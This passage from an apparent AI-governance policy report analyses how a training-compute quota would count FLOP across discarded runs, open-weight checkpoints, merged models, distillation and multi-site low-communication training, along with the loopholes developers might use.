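1. Count everything the developer spends on the way to the finished system. This stops a developer from leaving out discarded branches, work on datasets or the training of a teacher model.
2. Exclude resources that anyone can obtain free, such as openly published weights. The developer's own recent releases, perhaps from the six months before work on the model began, should still count. Otherwise it could publish a half-trained model and continue it with a clean record.
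3. Exclude work done only to reduce risks to society, so that developers have no reason to skimp on it. This exclusion opens a loophole, because a developer can describe ordinary training as safety work.
4. Accept reasonable estimates where exact figures are unavailable, for instance when a developer buys answers from another company's closed model.
5. Require an itemised report that an auditor can check, with reasons for every estimate and exclusion. This limits abuse of the three previous principles.
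6. Set separate limits on cost and compute. Data written by people is expensive but uses no compute, while machine-generated data is cheap and uses a lot, so a developer facing only one limit could switch between them.
7. Update the thresholds and counting rules regularly, perhaps every three or six months, to catch techniques that did not exist when officials wrote them.

The seventh principle would cause trouble under a quota. A run that was lawful when it began might exceed the quota halfway through because officials had changed the definition. A regulator could update the rules every six months but apply to each run the version in force when that run started.

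To compare the methods, suppose the developer uses two-thirds of the fourth stage's compute to generate private data and the other third to train on it. Suppose it also uses 0.4×10^26 FLOP on a branch it discards and 0.1×10^26 FLOP on safety tests. The table's figures are in units of 10^26 FLOP.

| Item | Compute used | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
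| Stages 1 to 3 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Generating private data | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Fine-tuning on that data | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Discarded branch | 0.4 | 0, if staff only learned from it | 0 | 0.4 |
| Safety tests | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 3.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 3.4 |

All of these totals are far above the European threshold of 10^25, so the choice of method would not affect whether the run crosses it. Under an annual quota of 10^26, the 0.5×10^26 difference between the Commission's total and that of Erben and colleagues would equal half a year's allowance.

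### Measuring each stage

Auditors can estimate a stage's FLOP from the chips or from the model. The estimate from the chips is

FLOP = number of chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation,

where utilisation is the share of the peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. The running example's 29,000 H100s reach 10^26 FLOP in 100 days only if they achieve 40% of a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second. Erben and colleagues put the usual range of utilisation at 20% to 60%, so the same chips over the same 100 days might have done anything from 0.5×10^26 to 1.5×10^26. An auditor without utilisation logs could not tell whether the developer had used half its quota or exceeded it by half.

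The estimate from the model is roughly 6 × the number of active weights × the number of training tokens (short pieces of text). A model with a trillion active weights needs about 17 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues found that the two methods differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average across 23 estimates, and they recommend taking the geometric mean. If the estimates for one run were 10^26 and 1.4×10^26 FLOP, the mean would be about 1.18×10^26, so the choice of method would decide whether the developer had broken a quota of 10^26 FLOP.

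A quota regulator would do better to make the chip-based estimate binding for the yearly total. It includes discarded work and experiments without anyone having to classify them, and if the estimate from the model is much lower, the auditor would know to ask what else the chips were doing. However, it misses work on hardware the developer doesn't control, such as producing synthetic data that the developer buys from another laboratory. The developer would have to declare that work separately.

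Margins of error that are reasonable for a reporting threshold are too generous for a quota. The European Commission accepts estimates within 30%, partly because developers often make them before training ends. A developer could therefore report 10^26 FLOP and use 1.3×10^26. Erben and colleagues would also let developers leave out minor activities that together use less than 20% of the total, arguing that thresholds work in factors of ten. Under a quota, that rule would let a developer use almost 1.25×10^26 FLOP and report 10^26. Officials could accept a rough estimate before the run and require measured figures that include every activity once it ends.

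### A limit on each year or on each model's history

A yearly quota counts what a licensee does, while a limit on a model's history counts what went into its weights. For the history, each checkpoint starts with the total of the checkpoint it came from:

history of the new model = history of its parent + FLOP spent since.

The two counts can give different results for the same work. Suppose that in one year a developer pre-trains a base model with 0.6×10^26 FLOP and makes two specialised versions from it with 0.3×10^26 each. Including the base model, each version took 0.9×10^26 FLOP to train, which is within a per-model limit of 10^26. The developer has used 1.2×10^26 in total, which exceeds a yearly quota of 10^26.

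The four-stage model shows the reverse. The developer can complete stage 1 and a third of stage 2 in the first year, the rest of stage 2 and two-thirds of stage 3 in the second, and the remainder in the third. It uses exactly 10^26 FLOP each year, as the quota allows, but the finished model has taken 3×10^26 FLOP to train.

The developer may not need three years. If the quota restarts every January and the developer has 87,000 H100s, it can use a full quota in about 33 days. It could use one quota in the last 33 days of the first year, another during the second year and a third in the first 33 days of the third year, finishing in a little over 14 months. If the quota instead applied to any twelve consecutive months, using three quotas would take about 25 months.

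Commercial pressure would discourage developers from spreading a training run over several years today. According to Erben and colleagues, leading training runs usually last two to four months and are unlikely ever to exceed a year. A quota weakens that pressure because rivals face the same limit. A competitor that starts a new run each year with 10^26 FLOP may still win through better algorithms, but it can't buy a bigger run.

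Whether spreading a training run over several quota periods matters depends on the quota's purpose. If the legislature wants to slow the industry down, the quota succeeds when a model takes two years to train instead of 100 days. If it wants to prevent models above a certain size until safety research catches up, only a limit on the total compute used to train a model, across all stages, does that.

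A history limit would also restrict developers who keep updating their models. A base model with 0.8×10^26 FLOP that receives 0.05×10^26 of further training each month would reach a limit of 10^26 after four months. The developer would then have to train a new model from scratch, using most of a yearly quota just to match the old one. Using both limits, with the history limit set higher, would leave some room for updates. With a yearly quota of 10^26 and a history limit of 2×10^26, this developer would have to stop after two years of updates. The legislature could raise the history limit on a published schedule.

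### Discarded runs and experiments

Discarded work counts toward a yearly quota because the developer used the compute. There are reasonable arguments for and against counting it toward a particular model's total. Erben and colleagues leave out discarded branches because they add nothing to the final weights. But the Commission counts rejected synthetic samples because the developer needed them to find the good ones, and the same reasoning can apply to training. If a developer trains five versions with 0.1×10^26 FLOP each and continues training only the best, it used 0.5×10^26 FLOP to produce and select that version. A regulator could count the versions the developer chose between and leave out runs that crashed.

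Developers will also ask for their quota back when a run fails because of a hardware fault. Returning it is risky unless the regulator can confirm that the developer has deleted the weights. A developer that kept a checkpoint from a supposedly failed run would benefit from compute that no longer counted against its quota.

Like small clusters, small experiments should count toward the annual quota, because a hundred exempt jobs of just under 10^24 FLOP each would add up to almost all of it. Counting them leaves less compute for the main model, but the legislature can allow for this when it sets the quota.

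### Open weights and sold checkpoints

Under Casper and colleagues' second principle, a licensee could publish a 10^26 FLOP checkpoint, wait seven months and continue training it as a new model, without counting the earlier compute. Their definition of a developer includes companies in formal partnership, so partners can't avoid the rule by publishing checkpoints for each other, but two laboratories with only an informal understanding could.

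Counting the training history of all open-weight models would close the gap but do a lot of damage. If a foreign laboratory published a model trained with 2×10^26 FLOP, a hospital that adapted it to medical records would exceed a history limit of 10^26 FLOP with its first step of training. The law could let anyone add a small fixed amount of training, say 10^24 FLOP, to a published model without it counting toward any limit. Beyond that amount, the model's whole history would count.

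Licensees could also pool their quotas by selling checkpoints to one another. Three licensees could train the 3×10^26 model in turn, each using its yearly quota and selling the checkpoint to the next. The rule on joint runs described earlier would count the whole run against each licensee's quota, but the regulator would have to show that they were acting together and not just trading. Under a history limit, the regulator wouldn't have to show this, because the third licensee would receive a model already at or over the limit.

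Developers could still sell checkpoints honestly. If a failing start-up sold a checkpoint with a history of 0.4×10^26 FLOP, the buyer could add up to 0.6×10^26 FLOP under a history limit of 10^26, and only the added compute would count against the buyer's yearly quota. The start-up would not get back the quota it had used.

For this to work, the seller has to hand over a record of the checkpoint's FLOP and of the checkpoints it came from. A regulator could presume that a checkpoint without a record has already used its whole history limit. Buyers would then insist on the record, and losing it would make a seller's model less valuable. The section on detection covers stages that nobody declares.

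### The cost of counting everything

Full counting takes work, and companies object to it. Casper and colleagues accept that the reports they propose would add to the regulatory burden and might expose sensitive technical information. Erben and colleagues warn that heavier verification raises costs and can harm the market, and they want their count to focus on large items.

For compute itself, the burden is probably modest. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a paper in the German parliament's lobby register, argues that developers will have to track training compute anyway, for example to calculate their energy consumption. Confidentiality is harder to protect, because an itemised account of a training run would be valuable to a competitor. Auditors could reduce the risk by reading the detailed logs on the developer's premises and taking away only the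 totals.

The objection about safety is more serious. If tests and safety training use up quota, each of them leaves the developer with a less capable model. This is why Casper and colleagues would exempt work such as teaching a model to refuse criminal requests, provided the developer can show that it doesn't also make the model more capable. Erben and colleagues oppose excluding safety training, because it is often hard to separate from training that improves capabilities and sometimes improves both safety and capabilities.

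The Commission's rule, which counts all training but not tests that leave the weights unchanged, is easier to enforce. A quota could add a separate allowance for safety training, perhaps 5% of the quota, which a developer would lose if it didn't use it. A developer that passed off ordinary training as safety work would then gain at most 5×10^24 FLOP. The regulator would also need to count the compute used for tests if the developer later trained on the results, since the tests would have produced training data.

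## Counting models made by merging or distilling others

A running total of FLOP is easy to keep for a model with a single line of checkpoints. A merged model comes from several lines, which often share their earliest checkpoints. A distilled model takes no weights from its teacher, so its record can start at zero even if training the teacher used a full quota. The regulator needs a counting rule for each case, and the right strictness depends partly on how well merging and distillation work.

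### Averaging the weights

The simplest way to merge models with identical designs is to average their corresponding weights. A weight that is 0.2 in one model and 0.6 in another becomes 0.4. This takes almost no compute, and the merged model is no larger or slower than the originals.

Averaging the weights of several models normally works only if the models started from the same checkpoint. A neural network can store the same skill in many different arrangements of weights, and two models trained from scratch will end up with different ones. A weight that helps with grammar in one model may help with arithmetic in the other, and the average may be no use for either. Copies of one checkpoint start with the same arrangement, and a little more training on different data leaves most of it intact.

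With more training, even copies of the same model drift too far apart to be averaged well. Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026), in *Train Separately, Merge Together*, trained copies of a model with seven billion weights on maths, code, tool use and safety. When the copies had gone through only fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the averaged model scored 36.9 on the paper's tests, compared with 31.3 for the original. When some had also gone through extra pre-training on large specialised collections of text, the averaged model scored 6.5.

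*Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models* (2026) proposes remedying this drift by training each copy on a mixture of all the subjects, weighted towards its own subject, which keeps the copies close enough to merge.

Developers also have ordinary reasons to merge models. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes a 32-billion-weight model for company use. Its developers found that a single reinforcement learning run on several kinds of task needed careful balancing, which they would have had to redo for each new skill. Merging separately trained copies instead let them add one skill at a time. A regulator therefore shouldn't treat merging as a sign of evasion.

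### Expert modules behind a router

Developers can avoid much of the damage from averaging by keeping the separately trained parts side by side. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains several modules, called experts, and a small router chooses which of them process each token. Developers usually train the experts together, but they can also train them separately and add the router afterwards.

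In *Branch-Train-MiX*, Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues (2024) copied Meta's seven-billion-weight Llama 2 and trained the copies separately on maths, code and Wikipedia. They then combined the copies by placing their feed-forward modules, which make up much of each layer, side by side as experts and averaging the remaining weights. Finally, they trained the combined model on all the data so that the router could learn which expert to use. The separate training used 453 billion tokens and the final step used 80 billion.

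*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) removed the need for the final step. Each participant receives the same public model, freezes its weights, and trains one new expert beside it. Because every expert learns to work with the same frozen model, the experts also work fairly well with each other. Without this coordinated training, the average score fell from 46.7 to 38.8. The aim was to let organisations such as hospitals and banks contribute to a model without handing over their data.

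Morrison and colleagues extended the method to fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Freezing all the shared weights hurt performance at these stages, so they unfroze more of them at each stage and averaged them at the end. Training the router used only 5% of the fine-tuning data.

*KALAVAI* (Kumaresan, 2026) kept specialist models intact and trained a router to combine their predictions. Training the router took only 500 steps, but every specialist has to process every token, so running three specialists takes about three times as much compute as running one.

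The table compares the merged models with a single model trained on all the subjects. The scores come from different tests, so they can be compared only within a row.

| Experiment | Averaged weights | Experts behind a router | One jointly trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sukhbaatar and colleagues | Not tested | 47.9 | 47.3, with slightly more compute |
| Shi and colleagues | 39.6 | 47.8 | 46.3 with the same FLOP, 51.5 with twice as much |
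| Morrison and colleagues | 6.5 | 49.1 | 50.5, retrained on all the data |
| Kumaresan (prediction error, so lower is better) | 2.486 | 2.218 | 2.229 |

### Three models of 10^26 FLOP against one of 3×10^26

These experiments don't support the idea that three affiliates could each train a model from scratch with 10^26 FLOP, put the three behind a router, and get the equivalent of a single 3×10^26 run. All the router methods above start from a shared checkpoint, and Kumaresan found that routing got worse when the specialists' starting checkpoints were even one training stage apart.

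If the affiliates share a checkpoint, their three models represent much less than 3×10^26 FLOP of separate training. In Branch-Train-MiX, the shared Llama 2 model was trained on 2 trillion tokens, and the maths and code copies were each trained on about 200 billion more. In FlexOlmo, the shared model was trained on a trillion tokens and each expert on another 50 billion. Shared training therefore accounted for at least nine-tenths of each model's training tokens.

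Suppose the affiliates keep to nine-tenths. Each model has a history of 10^26 FLOP, made up of a shared 0.9×10^26 and 0.1×10^26 of its own. The merged model then contains

0.9×10^26 + 3 × 0.1×10^26 = 1.2×10^26 FLOP.

Adding the three histories together gives 3×10^26 only because it counts the shared part three times.

The affiliates could use more of their compute for separate training. One could train the shared model with 0.9×10^26 FLOP and use its remaining 0.1×10^26 on an expert, while each of the others used its whole quota on its own expert. The merged model would then have been trained with the full 3×10^26 FLOP. But two of the experts would have had more separate training than shared training. That is far outside the range of these experiments and makes drift more likely.

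The merged models in the table roughly match a single model trained with similar compute, and FlexOlmo beats a single model that used the same compute but saw only half the data. In a larger test, Shi and colleagues added maths and code experts to a model already trained on 4 trillion tokens. The resulting model scored 52.8, compared with 49.8 for a standard model trained further from the same checkpoint with an equal training budget.

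However, the merged model in that test needed 2.5 times as much compute to answer a question. A developer that merges models can therefore get some of its model's ability from extra inference compute, which a training quota doesn't count.

A developer with three times the compute would normally train a larger model, so comparing a merged model with a single model of the same size is a weak test. Kumaresan's merged model beat its best specialist by 7.7%, but an ordinary model with 3.5 times as many weights beat that specialist by 10.9%. However, Branch-Train-MiX outscored a version of Llama 2 with nearly twice as many weights, helped by its extra maths and code data.

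All of these tests were also tiny compared with a quota. Even the shared model in FlexOlmo's larger test took only about 1.7×10^23 FLOP, using the usual estimate of 6 × weights × tokens, which is about 1/600 of 10^26. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist (2026) list training experts separately as one way to disguise a large run, but note that nobody yet knows whether the method works for frontier models.

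If it did, its main advantage would be speed. Three affiliates with 29,000 H100s each would need 300 days to finish a 3×10^26 run by passing one checkpoint along, since only one could work at a time. With merging, the first affiliate would train the shared model for 90 days, then all three could train experts at once. They would finish in about 190 days.

### How to count a merged model

Under a limit on a model's history, the regulator should count every piece of computation behind the merged model once:

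history of the merged model = shared checkpoint + separate training of each part + compute used to join them.

This gives 1.2×10^26 FLOP for the affiliates who kept to nine-tenths and 3×10^26 for those who used three full quotas. Counting only the highest history among the parts would be simpler, but it would put the first group's model at 10^26, exactly the limit, and let a developer add any number of experts without raising the count.

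Combining weights takes so little compute that no threshold on the size of a job would catch it, so the law has to treat the result as a new model however few FLOP the step takes. It also has to deal with companies that keep several separate models and send each question to whichever suits it best. Shi and colleagues tried this and scored only 40 to 41, against 47.8 for FlexOlmo. Many ordinary products also offer a choice of models, so counting these as one would catch a lot of innocent companies. A reasonable rule would count the models as one if the developer trained a component to make them work together or runs several of them on the same token.

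A yearly quota needs no special rule for merging, because the compute used to train each expert model counts toward the quota of the company that trained it, and the rules on affiliates and joint runs already cover companies that work together.

### What a student model learns from its teacher

In distillation, a model called the student trains on the outputs of another model, called the teacher. The student can differ from the teacher in size and design, and its developer doesn't need the teacher's weights.

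CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a think-tank paper, describes four uses of a teacher model. The teacher can write new training examples, show step-by-step reasoning for the student to imitate, remove errors and duplicates from the student's training data, or grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning. A developer that owns the teacher can also train the student on the probabilities the teacher gives to each possible next token.

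Distillation saves compute because the student doesn't repeat the teacher's search for good answers. A model learning to solve hard problems by trial and error may fail many times for each success, while a student can train on the successes alone. According to CNAS, Epoch AI estimated that the fine-tuning data for DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model totaled only 6.4 billion tokens. Training a model with a trillion active weights once on that many tokens would take about 4×10^22 FLOP, less than 0.05% of a 10^26 FLOP quota.

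Training the student still takes compute. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says a student's abilities depend partly on how much compute the developer has for training and partly on how many of the teacher's outputs it can obtain.

### What distillation is worth

Most of the recent evidence concerns Chinese companies distilling American models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimated that these exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, according to CNAS. Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at its models' reasoning.

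Kundu, in *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities*, reported a larger accusation in June, when Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June to Alibaba. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, describes an Alibaba campaign of 151 million exchanges that came to light in September and concentrated on software engineering. These figures come from companies that compete with the accused, and they measure how much text the campaigns collected, not how much the resulting models improved.

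CNAS explains that measuring the improvement directly would require training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data. Outsiders have neither the models nor the data, and at the frontier the runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. CNAS cites small experiments by Epoch AI in which distillation clearly helped on particular tests. It also argues that successful companies would be unlikely to run such large distillation campaigns if they didn't benefit. That is a fair argument that distillation helps, but it doesn't show how much.

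The best-known estimate of how much distillation helps Chinese laboratories comes from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, as summarised by ChinaTalk. The leading American laboratories have access to about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months, judging by how ability has grown with compute in the past. The Institute estimates that distillation closes about 6.5 months of that gap, but it relied on scarce evidence, such as DeepSeek's own distillation experiments with R1.

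ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese laboratories are 6 to 7 months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow them closely. The first figure is close to Epoch AI's measurement of an average gap of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. The second draws on the Institute's work, so it doesn't independently confirm the Institute's estimate.

A compute regulator can convert the months into FLOP. If each extra month of lead takes the same multiple of compute, a 16-fold advantage gives 13 months and a fourfold advantage gives 6.5, because 4 × 4 = 16. Distillation would then have helped Chinese laboratories roughly as much as having four times the compute. Developers under a flat quota would probably gain no more than this, because the Chinese laboratories were distilling models from companies with far more compute, whereas licensees with equal quotas would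 be distilling models not much stronger than their own.

Some observers think the estimates are too high. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a blog post, argues that distillation gives a model a good start in reasoning but is far from the main driver of Chinese progress. According to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, the three campaigns Anthropic reported in February had a very mixed impact, and most distillation is fairly harmless processing of existing data.

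The value of distillation may also be falling. ChinaTalk reports that Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning, and that Anthropic says early evidence points to a drop of 90–99% in the data that distillers collect. Anthropic expects distillers to adapt, and users can still see the edits and commands of a model that writes software.

It's also unclear how close a student can get to its teacher. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, quotes a White House memorandum of April 2026 which claimed that models from unauthorised distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original". He replies that this no longer always holds, citing the cybersecurity skills of the Chinese model GLM 5.1. A student can overtake its teacher in some areas if its developer adds good training of its own, so a regulator can't assume that a distilled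 model is always weaker than its teacher.

### Other gains from following a leader

ChinaTalk calls everything a follower gains from a leader "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding close behind another rider. Distillation is only one part of this. A follower can also copy efficiency improvements that a leader has already shown to work, or wait a few months and buy the same specialised data and practice tasks at a much lower price. Knowledge also spreads when researchers publish or change jobs, and spies may steal secrets.

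Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives the example of AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months, with limited public information. Several laboratories similarly followed OpenAI's first reasoning model with their own. Just knowing that something is possible can persuade a company to invest in it.

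The sources of a model's capability are hard to separate, even for a single model. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is probably the most capable Chinese model, according to CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. A joint American and British assessment put it about six months behind American models in cyber skills. The White House attributed its capability to both banned American chips in Thailand and data from distillation. Nobody outside Moonshot can tell how much each contributed.

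A compute quota can't directly limit most of these gains, since hiring a rival's engineer or reading its papers uses no compute. Distillation does use compute, which a regulator can estimate and count against someone's quota. The other gains still matter to the quota's purpose. ChinaTalk argues that if American laboratories slowed down, Chinese ones would have less to learn from and would slow down too. A quota on the leading developers might therefore also slow companies outside the regulator's reach, at least those that follow closely.

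### Three ways to charge a student

Suppose a developer trained a teacher model with 10^26 FLOP. Generating training data from it takes 10^24 FLOP, enough for roughly 500 billion tokens if the teacher has a trillion active weights and uses about two operations per weight per token. Another developer trains a student model on that data with 2×10^25 FLOP. The regulator could count only the student's training against its developer's quota, count the data generation too, or also count the teacher's training. The counting methods compared in the last section roughly match these options.

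| Charge to the student's developer | FLOP | Closest counting method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's training | 2×10^25 | Erben and colleagues | Developers can have others generate data at no cost to their quota |
| Training and generation | 2.1×10^25 | European Commission | A distilled model starts with an almost clean history |
| Training, generation and teacher | 1.21×10^26 | Casper and colleagues, except for freely published teachers | Counts the same teacher many times and blocks ordinary uses |

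Counting only the student's training would change little in this example, because generation is just 5% of the total. But a developer could use outside data suppliers, the gap noted earlier, to replace some of its training with much more generation. It could pay a supplier to use 9×10^25 FLOP to generate attempts at hard problems and select the best, then train on them with 2×10^25 FLOP. Its account would show only 2×10^25 of the 1.1×10^26 FLOP used in total.

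Adding the compute used to generate the teacher's output to the student's total closes this gap. The student's developer may not know how much compute a rival's closed model uses per token, so the regulator could publish a standard figure. At two operations per weight per token, a model with a trillion active weights would use 2×10^18 FLOP per million tokens. The count should include rejected tokens, as it does under the European Commission's guidelines, and also tokens used only to grade the student's work.

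A yearly quota probably shouldn't count the teacher's training compute against the student's developer, because that compute already counted against the quota of the teacher's developer in the year the teacher was trained. If one developer trained both models in the same year, both would count against its quota, so a developer that used its whole 10^26 FLOP on the teacher would have none left for the student.

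If a limit applies to all the compute in a model's history, however, leaving out the teacher's compute lets a developer get around the limit by distillation. Suppose the limit is 10^26 FLOP. The developer trains a first model up to the limit, then distils it into a new model for 2.1×10^25 FLOP and uses the remaining 7.9×10^25 to improve it. If distillation passed on all of the first model's ability, the second would be about as good as one trained with 1.79×10^26 FLOP, and a third generation would reach 2.58×10^26. In practice some ability would be lost each time, but each model would still be recorded as using exactly 10^26 FLOP.

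The history limit should therefore count the teacher's compute if the same developer or one of its affiliates trained the teacher. The second model's history would then be 2×10^26, so the developer could not lawfully train it.

Without an exception, this rule would also forbid the small, cheap versions of large models that developers make for phones and routine tasks. The law could exempt a student whose own compute, including generation, is less than a quarter of its teacher's. The student in the example used 21%, so it would be exempt. If its developer kept training it past 25%, the law would add the teacher's compute to its history. Developers couldn't gain much by distilling a chain of exempt students, because each one would have to use less than a quarter of the compute of the one before.

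The exemption should cover only students with a single teacher. Otherwise, three affiliates could train separate specialists in maths, code and science with 10^26 FLOP each, then distil all three into one student. That student's total compute history would be 3.23×10^26 FLOP, including 10^24 FLOP of generation from each teacher.

### One teacher with many students

Charging the teacher to every student's yearly quota goes badly wrong when the teacher is popular. If 20 independent companies each distilled a student from the same teacher, the companies and the teacher's developer would actually have used

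10^26 + 20 × 2.1×10^25 = 5.2×10^26 FLOP.

The regulator would have charged them

10^26 + 20 × 1.21×10^26 = 2.52×10^27 FLOP,

nearly five times as much. Each student would also be over its developer's quota, including a student with a training run of only 10^22 FLOP. According to CNAS, OpenAI is among the companies that sell tools for distilling their models, and the Allen Institute for AI used distillation for its open model Olmo 3. A rule that made all of this unlawful would push companies to hide where their data came from.

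The regulator could instead divide the teacher's 10^26 FLOP among its 20 students, counting 5×10^24 toward each. But the first student would be assigned the full amount until others appeared, and the regulator would have to recalculate the earlier students' shares each time another appeared. A developer could also reduce its own share by arranging for a few extra companies to train token students.

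A history limit avoids the double counting because a history describes a model and doesn't use up the developer's quota, so twenty students can have the same teacher in their histories.

### Open-weight teachers and teachers whose owners refuse

A developer that distils an open-weight model can run the teacher on its own chips, in which case its yearly quota already counts the compute used to generate the teacher's outputs. Also counting the teacher's training compute would do the same damage as counting the full history of every published checkpoint, so a history limit should include that compute only if the developer or an affiliate published the teacher.

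This leaves a gap. If a foreign laboratory outside the quota published a model trained with 10^27 FLOP, every licensee could distil it using a few per cent of its yearly quota. The regulator could set a tighter limit on the tokens a licensee may take from such a model, but it would then be restricting the use of a file that anyone can download. CNAS also points out that once one company has distilled a closed model and published the result, others can freely distil the published model. Nobody could then reliably tell which teachers a student's abilities came from.

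The legality of distilling a rival's model without its consent is disputed. Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee that the reported campaigns breached the American companies' terms of service. A Chinese response, Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), calls distillation a widely accepted industry technique. A US House of Representatives committee has approved a bill that would direct the government to identify and punish unauthorised distillation by foreign companies.

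A quota regulator doesn't have to settle this dispute, but it must not let unauthorised distillation use less quota than authorised distillation. If it counted the teacher's compute only when the two companies had a contract, as a rule on joint runs might, a licensee would save quota by taking the data without asking. The regulator should count the same compute for generating the data whether or not the teacher's developer consented.

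The regulator must also charge the compute used to generate the teacher's outputs to the student's developer, even when the work ran on a rival's chips. At Lambert's estimated length per exchange, a campaign of 151 million exchanges would contain 1.4 to 3.8 trillion tokens. If the teacher had a trillion active weights, generating them would take about 3×10^24 to 8×10^24 FLOP. If the regulator charged this to the rival that owned the chips, that company would lose 3% to 8% of a yearly quota to its competitor's distillation.

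A licensee is unlikely to declare data that it took in breach of a contract, because the declaration would also be evidence for the rival's lawsuit. The regulator could keep declarations confidential, but it would mostly have to rely on reports from the owners of the teacher models, who can see unusual volumes of requests and have reason to complain. Those reports alone shouldn't decide how much compute is charged to the licensee, since an exaggerated complaint would use up part of a competitor's quota.

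## Training one model across many sites

Merging and distillation combine models that already exist. A developer can also train a single model at several sites at once, with the sites exchanging updates. How much this hinders a quota regulator depends on who runs the sites and whether the regulator knows about them.

### Declared, pooled and hidden sites

A large company may link data centres that it has already declared. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) reports that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 and Google trained Gemini 1.5 across several data centres, although the distances between the sites are not public. Companies do this mainly because enough electricity is easier to find in several places than in one. By 2025 the largest runs drew well over 100 megawatts, and forecasts for 2030 reach 5 gigawatts.

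In this case the regulator only has to count the compute correctly. It can apply the functional test suggested earlier for split plants and add up the compute of every site that worked on the same weights.

Volunteers and small companies can also pool their chips over the internet. Kryś and colleagues call this decentralised training, and use "distributed training" for runs that one organisation coordinates. A regulator can usually find a pooled run, because organisers advertise for participants, but has to decide whose quota it uses. The rule suggested earlier for joint ventures, counting the run against the quota of everyone who receives the weights, fails if anyone can download them. It makes more sense to count the run against the organiser's quota, because the organiser writes the software, chooses the data and decides whose updates to accept. If a sponsor pays the participants, the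 regulator can treat them as the sponsor's contractors. Kryś and colleagues warn that a network might eventually run without any organiser, though none had fully done so by mid-2025.

Even a perfect counting rule gives the wrong total if a developer leaves a cluster out of its return, or reports that a cluster is serving customers when it is training. The regulator has to find the missing chips, or find out what the misreported ones are doing, before it can count them correctly.

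### How distant sites stay in step

In ordinary training, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and works on a different part of the same batch of text. At each step the groups average their proposed changes to the weights, so the copies stay identical. The cables inside a data centre carry hundreds of gigabits a second, so these exchanges are quick.

An ordinary internet connection is far too slow for sites to exchange updates at every training step. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) considers a model with 671 billion weights, the size of DeepSeek-V3. At each step, a site has to send and receive 671 billion 32-bit numbers, which takes about eight days at 60 megabits a second, a typical home upload speed. The run has about 235,000 steps, so the exchanges would take about 5,000 years.

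Low-communication training makes the exchanges much rarer. The best-known method is DiLoCo (short for "distributed low-communication"), which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, on its own share of the data, without contacting the others. Each then works out how far its weights have moved from the version they all started with, and the sites average these changes:

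average change = (change at site 1 + change at site 2 + … + change at site M) / M.

Suppose a weight starts at 0.50. After 100 steps it has reached 0.56 at one site and 0.52 at another. The changes are 0.06 and 0.02, the average is 0.04, and both sites continue from about 0.54. DiLoCo also adds momentum, which moves a weight further if it moved in the same direction in recent rounds. In the DiLoCo experiments, this gave much better models than simple averaging.

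If the sites exchange updates every 100 steps instead of every step, they send a hundredth as much data. They can save more by compressing each update. In Covenant-72B, a 2026 run described below, each site sent only the largest 1.6% of its changes, in shortened form, and carried the rest over to the next round. This made each update about 146 times smaller. Because the sites also exchanged updates only every 30 steps, each sent about 4,400 times less data than in ordinary training. With the same savings, the uploads in Epoch AI's example would take about seven months instead of more than 2,500 years. Downloads shrink less, because each site has to fetch every other site's updates.

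Less frequent exchanges reduce the total traffic but not the size of each burst, and chips may sit idle during a burst. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, simulated this for a model with 405 billion weights. To keep the chips computing 95% of the time, ordinary training needed links of about 324 gigabits a second between sites. Exchanging every 100 steps reduced this to 34, and every 300 steps to 13. If the chips could be idle half the time, 2 gigabits a second was enough with exchanges every 100 steps. Newer versions of DiLoCo spread out the traffic by sending the weights in fragments while training continues.

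### Why more sites waste more computation

Between exchanges, each copy of the model trains only on its own data, so the copies drift apart. Regular averaging prevents the severe damage that drift causes when developers average finished models, but some of the training at each site still cancels out or repeats training done elsewhere. This waste grows with the number of copies.

Charles and colleagues measured it by training models of different sizes on the same data with different numbers of copies. The table shows how much higher the prediction error was than in ordinary training. A negative figure means the divided run did better.

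| Model size | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million weights | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million weights | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion weights | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion weights | −0.19% | +0.29% | Not tested |

These differences look small, but prediction error falls very slowly as compute rises, so a small increase in error can cancel a lot of computation. Epoch AI estimates from these results that going from one site to eight has the same effect as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. It extrapolates this to a factor of about 6 for 10,000 sites. The second figure follows if every eightfold increase in sites costs another factor of 1.5:

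loss factor = 1.5^k, where 8^k is the number of sites.

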